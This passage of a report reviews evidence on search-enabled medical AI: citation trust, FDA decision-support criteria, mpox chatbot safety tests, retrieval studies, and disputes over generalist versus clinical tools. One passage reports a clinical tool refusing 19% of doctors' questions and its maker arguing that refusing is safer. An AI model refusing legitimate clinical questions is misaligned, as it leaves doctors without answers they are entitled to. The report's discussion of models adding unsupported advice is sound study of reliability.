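Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found people trust a model's answers more when the answers include citations. Citations can raise trust even among readers who don't open the links, and those readers can't adjust their trust to how well the sources support the answer.

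Doctors may respond similarly, though the evidence is weaker. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts compared OpenEvidence with three general-purpose models, using scores that add up to about zero across the four. OpenEvidence scored 26.2 for verifiability when experts judged the text alone and 59.7 when they also saw its citations. Its accuracy score also rose, from 24.7 to 35.7, but the confidence intervals overlap slightly, so some of the rise could be chance. The experts may have opened the sources and confirmed the claims, or the citations may have made the claims look more accurate.

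### Why the law cares about checking

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check an answer can determine whether the software that gave it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this exclusion in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The latest version is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued 23 days earlier.

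To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

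Software that has a medical purpose and fails any of the four criteria can be regulated as a device, which may mean it needs FDA clearance before sale. The agency chooses not to enforce the device rules for some products. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria are part of the statute.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the sources, for example a guideline with its date or version. It also recommends that the software point out missing patient data and show the most important information first. A short quotation next to each claim seems to fit this advice better than a link to a whole guideline.

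The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive tasks to meet the fourth criterion. A professional probably won't have time to review the basis of the advice, and time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, many health care settings could count as time-critical. In the Hondius case, software that advises whether to isolate a feverish passenger immediately might be a device, while software that only helps plan a repeat test might not.

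The exclusion covers only software for health professionals. The FDA considers software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers to be a device, although other policies may exempt it from enforcement.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, but doctors may not open the links. The FDA's recommendations for meeting it set no minimum share of statements that the cited sources must support. A developer could list a dated guideline beside every recommendation and still have a model that regularly adds details the guideline doesn't contain.

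## How systems with search perform in tests and in clinics

Researchers need to test a chatbot's finished answers as well as the steps behind them, because a patient who asks about mpox sees only the answer. But a high score on such a test does not show that search helped. A chatbot that answers 90% of questions safely with search might answer 70% or 95% safely without it.

To isolate the effect of search, researchers have to give the same model the same questions with and without sources and change nothing else. The difference between the two scores is the gain in the formula given earlier. Comparing two products, such as ChatGPT and OpenEvidence, cannot measure this gain because they also differ in their language models, hidden instructions and usual answer length, any of which could explain a better score.

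### Six chatbots on mpox

In *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 52 questions to six chatbots with web search switched on in May 2026. They took the questions from search trends, online forums, patient leaflets and guidelines, and chose them to cover both common worries and situations where bad advice could do harm. Each chatbot answered each question once, in English, for a total of 312 answers.

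A doctor and a nurse specialising in infectious diseases wrote reference answers based mainly on official guidance. Five other clinicians compared the chatbots' answers with these, without being told which chatbot had written each one. An answer counted as unsafe if at least three of the five called it unsafe.

| Chatbot | Safe answers out of 52 | Safe (%) | Median accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
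| ChatGPT | 48 | 92.3 | 4 |
| Doubao | 48 | 92.3 | 3 |
| Gemini | 47 | 90.4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 47 | 90.4 | 3 |
| Copilot | 46 | 88.5 | 3 |
| Qwen | 45 | 86.5 | 3 |

The differences in safety could easily be due to chance. With only 52 questions, ChatGPT's 92.3% is compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 97%. The differences in accuracy are clearer. Four of the chatbots typically gave answers that were safe but only "partially accurate" (a score of 3). The researchers used paid accounts for ChatGPT and Gemini and free ones for the other four, which may explain much of the gap in accuracy.

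The five clinicians later rated how much harm the 31 unsafe answers could do. They judged the potential harm minor for five answers, moderate for 24 and major for two. In one of the two major cases, a chatbot told a mother with suspected mpox that she could continue breastfeeding directly but did not properly explain the precautions.

Ten of the unsafe answers were wrong about how mpox spreads or how to control infection, and five were wrong or too optimistic about vaccines. Six gave unverified facts about a particular place or time, a problem that search is supposed to prevent. One chatbot estimated the size of the local outbreak without asking which country the user was in. It needed to ask that before searching, so a better search engine would not have prevented the error.

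If one answer in ten is unsafe and the errors are independent, someone who asks five questions has about a 41% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. The real figure may be lower, because the researchers deliberately included risky questions. It may also be higher, because an answer counted as safe even if two of the five clinicians considered it unsafe.

Zheng and colleagues did not test the chatbots without search, so the study cannot show whether search prevented unsafe answers or caused some of them. People had also written extensively about mpox since 2022, so the models' training data probably included a good deal about it, leaving less for search to add than in an outbreak that began last month.

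### The same model with and without sources

In an earlier study, *Use of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for COVID-19 Fact-Checking*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with and without retrieval, a comparison the mpox study lacks. They asked the model to judge whether claims about Covid-19 were true or false, first alone and then with four retrieval systems. The corpus held the abstracts of 126,984 papers published between January 2020 and January 2024.

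The simplest system fetched passages once and answered from them. Another searched with two embedding models instead of one. The other two used GPT-4 to check whether the passages were relevant and whether they supported the answer. If the passages were irrelevant, one searched the web and the other rewrote the query and tried again.

The researchers used 500 claims from social media and news outlets and 500 that GPT-4 generated from the abstracts. Half the claims in each set were true.

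| System | Accuracy on real claims (%) | Accuracy on generated claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 85.6 | 96.0 |
| Simple retrieval | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Two embedding models | 95.1 | 97.8 |
| Checks and web search | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| Checks and rewritten queries | 97.3 | 97.8 |

Retrieval added 9 to 12 points on the real claims but less than 2 on the generated ones, where GPT-4 already did well alone. The gain formula predicts this pattern. Without retrieval, for example, GPT-4 rejected the true claim that hydroxychloroquine is not safe or effective against Covid-19, while all four retrieval systems accepted it.

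An accuracy of 97.3% on 500 claims would mean 486.5 correct answers, which is not a whole number. Perhaps the researchers left out some claims on which a system gave no verdict, since the prompt allowed the model to answer that it didn't know. If so, the gain may be slightly smaller than it appears.

A more serious limitation is that the systems had the benefit of hindsight, because they judged the claims with papers published up to January 2024. Many of the real claims are rumours of the kind that spread early in the pandemic, for example that avocado and mint tea cure the disease. In March 2020, the same search would have found very few papers on hydroxychloroquine and Covid-19, and no large trials. The study is good evidence that retrieval helps once researchers have studied a disease for several years.

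### Public health guidance in the UK

*Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on a much larger scale, with official guidance instead of papers. A language model wrote 7,929 multiple-choice questions from 687 UK government documents. The systems being tested searched those same documents, split into 5,358 passages.

With retrieval, the seven largest of the 11 models scored between 98.5% and 99.5%. Even Phi-4-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 97.1%. The exception was Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model, which scored 66.4%. The best score without retrieval was 92.5%, by GPT-4.5 in the same team's 2025 study. People allowed a quick look at a search engine had scored 88%.

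The comparison with GPT-4.5 is strong evidence that retrieval helped, because a model as small as Phi-4-4B would be very unlikely to beat GPT-4.5 on British public health guidance from stored knowledge alone. But since the comparison is between different models, it does not show how much retrieval improved any one model.

Questions about emerging infections were no harder than the rest. The benchmark groups them with tuberculosis, travel and diseases that spread from animals, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 99.2% on that group. But every question was drawn from the corpus, so the corpus always contained an answer. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a system reports that there is no guidance yet, which is often the most important test in the first days of an outbreak.

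The high scores also depended on a good search. The best single embedding model ranked the right passage in its top ten for 98% of questions, and BM25, a word-matching method, did so for 91%. The figure was only 63% for MedCPT, the embedding model used in the searches that 18 experts had examined, perhaps partly because Feldman and colleagues appear to have used only the part of MedCPT designed for questions and not the part for documents. Combining MedCPT with word matching raised its figure to 94%, and doing the same with every other embedding model improved their results too. The benefit of word matching is encouraging for new diseases, where exact names matter.

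Multiple-choice questions are also easier than the ones doctors face with patients, because they list the possible answers. A model can often rule out the wrong options using a passage that is only related to the question. When the researchers supplied only one passage, it was the right one at most 80% of the time, yet accuracy stayed high.

The researchers therefore also had the models answer 760 questions in free text. Another language model judged the answers against the passage each question came from. Most medium and large models covered the necessary points in roughly 88% to 97% of answers, but even the best model kept to the guidance in only 64% of its answers. The rest added claims or advice that were not in the passage.

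Some of those additions may have been correct, because the judge was given only one passage and the support could have been elsewhere in the guidance. Extra advice can still do harm if it is meant for someone else. The judge also assessed whether the answers were factually consistent with the guidance, but it agreed with two human reviewers hardly more often than chance. There is therefore no reliable figure for free-text answers to set beside the 99% for multiple-choice questions.

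### Tests on outbreaks after the cutoff

The most useful test for an emerging disease would use an outbreak that began after the model's training cutoff. Neither the Covid-19 study nor the UK study did this. Thede and colleagues came closer by testing small models on cancer research from 2025 onwards. Their test still differs from an outbreak, because a new drug comparison is published as a finished study, whereas the first information about an outbreak is a few notices that soon go out of date.

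Research on language models in infectious diseases also includes few tests of search. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies published up to September 2025. Only five explicitly used retrieval or agents, and about two thirds of the 31 relied on invented cases or prepared questions.

According to the review's abstract, retrieval raised specificity, the share of uninfected patients that a model correctly clears, from 35% to 75%. Those figures come from a study of bloodstream infections linked to catheters, in which the model did better once it had the missing parts of the patients' charts. The result provides no evidence about searching the medical literature.

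The Hondius outbreak would make a good test. Researchers could take a model trained before May 2026 and ask it the same questions with no documents, with only the documents available on 5 May, and with those available on 29 May. They would need to count abstentions separately, because "the species is not yet known" was correct on 5 May but wrong by 29 May.

### A literature search that did not help

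Search can also put a tool at a disadvantage if it covers the wrong documents. Around the start of 2024, Abosi, Kobayashi and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Microsoft Copilot and OpenEvidence on 31 questions that staff had put to the infection control team at a hospital in Iowa (*A head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of commercially available large language models*, 2025). The questions concerned isolation precautions, exposure to infectious diseases and cleaning. Three specialists scored the answers.

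GPT-4 did best, with an acceptable score in 98.9% of ratings, and OpenEvidence was the least accurate. Abosi and colleagues think this is likely because OpenEvidence mainly searched PubMed and peer-reviewed articles, while the other tools also drew on websites and textbooks. This is plausible, since some answers are found in agency guidelines or hospital policies. For example, a nurse exposed to chickenpox needs to know how long to stay off work, and a search of journals may find only studies of the virus.

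The study did not test this explanation by giving OpenEvidence a broader corpus. The researchers added an instruction to the prompt to follow CDC guidelines. This generally lowered accuracy, although it helped OpenEvidence with questions about exposed patients. GPT-4's score fell only from 98.9% to 97.9%, a difference of about one rating out of 93. Such an instruction is also a weak substitute for searching the CDC's website.

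The scoring was lenient, since an answer that was about equally right and wrong still counted as acceptable. The specialists also judged answers by their own hospital's policies, which no outside tool could have had full access to. The tools tested are now almost three years out of date. In another study in the review by Gorenshtein and colleagues, OpenEvidence and Copilot were the most accurate on guideline questions, at 94.4%, compared with 92.9% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

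Still, the explanation matters for outbreaks, because a tool that searched only journals on 5 May 2026 would have found many articles about hantaviruses but none about the Hondius.

### General models against clinical tools

In June 2026 a much larger argument began over whether doctors need specialised tools. Nature Medicine published a study by researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital and medical school in New York, in which general-purpose models outperformed two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The second belongs to the publisher Wolters Kluwer and answers from its widely used medical reference work.

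*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the first version of a study that changed a great deal before publication. It compared general models with clinical tools on two public tests. MedQA consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and HealthBench scores answers to health conversations against criteria written by doctors. The general models scored higher than the clinical tools on both tests, and GPT-5 did best.

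In the *Peer Review File*, the journal's reviewers objected that OpenAI had built HealthBench, an OpenAI model had graded the answers, and an OpenAI model had come first. They also noted that both tests were public, so the questions could have been in the models' training data, and that no doctor had checked the answers.

In response, the researchers updated the general models to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and replaced the single grader with a panel of those same three models, which were therefore still grading themselves and one another. More usefully, they added a third test of 100 questions that clinicians had asked NYU Langone's internal version of GPT during their work. Three doctors from a group of twelve scored each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written it.

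| System | Average score (1 to 4) | Questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19 |

All 12 doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools. OpenEvidence trailed most on clarity, with an average score of 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. They found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or invented facts.

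The *Peer Review File* quotes the methods section as stating that "search tools were enabled for all runs". The study therefore compares general models that can search the web with clinical tools that search chosen sources. It provides no evidence that a model can do without sources, although a reader who sees only the headline could easily think it does.

### What the companies objected to

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. The company argued that the general models had probably seen the public test questions in training. The objection is reasonable for MedQA and HealthBench but does not apply to the 100 hospital questions, which had never been public.

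The company also alleged a conflict of interest, claiming that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stands by its results and disclosed its relevant interests as the rules required. If the allegation is true, it is more of a reason to examine how the researchers chose the questions than to distrust the doctors' scores, because the doctors did not know whose answers they were reading.

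UpToDate criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous standard for the right answer. Others cannot reproduce the sample because the researchers released only some of the questions. The doctors often disagreed about exact scores, but they were within one point of each other at least about 90% of the time. That level of agreement is enough to separate the two groups of systems but not to rank the three general models.

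Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer also complained that the study "confused clinical quality and complete-sounding answers" and argued that refusing a vague or risky question may be safer than answering it, as The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* reported. The refusals could matter a lot to the result. If every refusal received the lowest score of 1, UpToDate's other answers would have averaged about 3.7, level with Gemini's. One would have to read the 19 questions to judge whether the refusals were wise.

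The researchers queried the general models through an API, a direct connection for software, but typed questions into the clinical tools' websites because those tools had no public API. A website may shorten or reformat an answer, which could have lowered OpenEvidence's score for clarity. The researchers also queried the general models in February 2026 but used the clinical tools partly in September and November 2025, so some of the clinical tools' answers to the public tests may have been months older.

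### The opposite result

Later in June, a preprint reached the opposite conclusion. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that other doctors had asked OpenEvidence. They preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on every measure, including accuracy and completeness. The general models could search the web in this study too.

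For each system, the researchers subtracted the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Brevity may have lowered GPT-5.5's score, since the doctors tended to prefer longer answers and its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence still led when its answer was the shorter one, so length does not explain its lead.

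OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. It emailed 12,000 doctors. Only 1.2% completed the evaluation, and about half of those who did had OpenEvidence accounts. None of the authors works for the company, and a statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Two of the authors, Patel and Jena, also worked with OpenEvidence employees on the JAMA study of how doctors use the product.

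Doctors with OpenEvidence accounts rated it more favourably than other doctors did, but both groups preferred it. Because the response rate was so low, the doctors who took part may have differed from those who ignored the email. But the answers were unlabelled, so that difference alone seems unlikely to explain the preference.

The source of the questions probably matters more. General models did better on NYU Langone's questions, which came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a GPT model, while OpenEvidence did better on the preprint's questions, which came from doctors who had chosen OpenEvidence. Doctors may well ask the two kinds of tool different kinds of questions. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model.

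This cannot be the whole explanation, because the preprint also included 187 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's own test, and OpenEvidence won on those too, by a smaller margin. Another difference is that the preprint's doctors compared two systems' answers side by side, on questions from their own specialty, while NYU Langone's 12 doctors scored each answer separately.

### A test of harm

A third comparison, in which OpenEvidence did not run the survey, also favoured the clinical tools. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. The cases cover ten specialties, including infectious diseases. Specialists and other doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do.

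A later version of the study compared 20 language models with four clinical retrieval tools. Following a system's advice exactly could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among them. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any system.

Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test that the patient needed. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, reports that omissions made up 76.6% of all harmful errors. The automatic grader was strict and often counted advice as missing if the answer only implied it. But the pattern is much the same as with revised guidelines, where models more often dropped part of a new recommendation than kept the old one. A system that checks only whether each sentence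 is true would miss most of these errors.

In this study, the researchers also tested clinical products by hand, through their websites, on some of the cases. Every product available both ways scored lower on its website than through its API. This gives some support to the complaint that NYU Langone's method put the clinical tools at a disadvantage, although the two rounds took place at slightly different times and the products may have changed in between.

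OpenEvidence objected to this test too. Doximity, a rival company, had the highest score, and OpenEvidence's chief executive complained that Doximity's tool had been allowed a retest. He also said that the study was not peer-reviewed, though the preprint his own company had helped to produce was not peer-reviewed either.

None of the three studies establishes which kind of product is better or isolates the effect of search. A hospital choosing a tool for outbreaks would learn more by testing each candidate on a few dozen questions about a recent outbreak, using the version its doctors would use.

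### What doctors do with the answers

A correct answer helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Wu and colleagues studied this step in a randomised trial with 101 generalist doctors in the United States. Each doctor wrote treatment plans for six of the NOHARM cases. They could use only conventional resources for two cases, chat with GPT-5.4 for another two, and use anything they liked, including clinical AI tools, for the last two.

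The plans were better when the doctors had access to AI, either GPT-5.4 or tools of their own choice. Some doctors with access never used it. Those who did scored higher still, but more careful doctors may have been more likely to choose to use it.

The doctors also exchanged only 1.8 rounds of messages with GPT-5.4 on average, and they left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. The assisted plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. If the doctors had added every suggestion to their own ideas, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' and the model's.

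Even if a system in the Hondius case found the WHO notice, included the footnote and told the doctor to retest the feverish passenger, the doctor could still leave the test out of the plan. Better search cannot prevent that. Putting the most urgent action first in the answer might, but the trial did not test this.

The trial assessed doctors' written plans for cases on paper, so it showed an effect on their decisions but did not measure effects on patients. It also tested access to AI in general rather than search. The Japanese mpox trial timed data extraction, which is even less directly related to patient care.

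The evidence on patient outcomes is weaker. In July 2026 the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there was not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems would improve outcomes. Rodman answered that nobody expects reference material to do so. That is reasonable for looking up a dose, since few hospitals would ask for a trial before buying a textbook. But products that recommend what to do for a particular patient do more than a textbook does, and they should meet a higher standard.

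A trial of patient outcomes would be very difficult in a small outbreak. The Hondius outbreak, for example, had far too few cases to show whether a search tool saved lives. Hospitals could more realistically measure whether doctors with the tool isolated the right patients sooner and repeated the tests that WHO's rule required.
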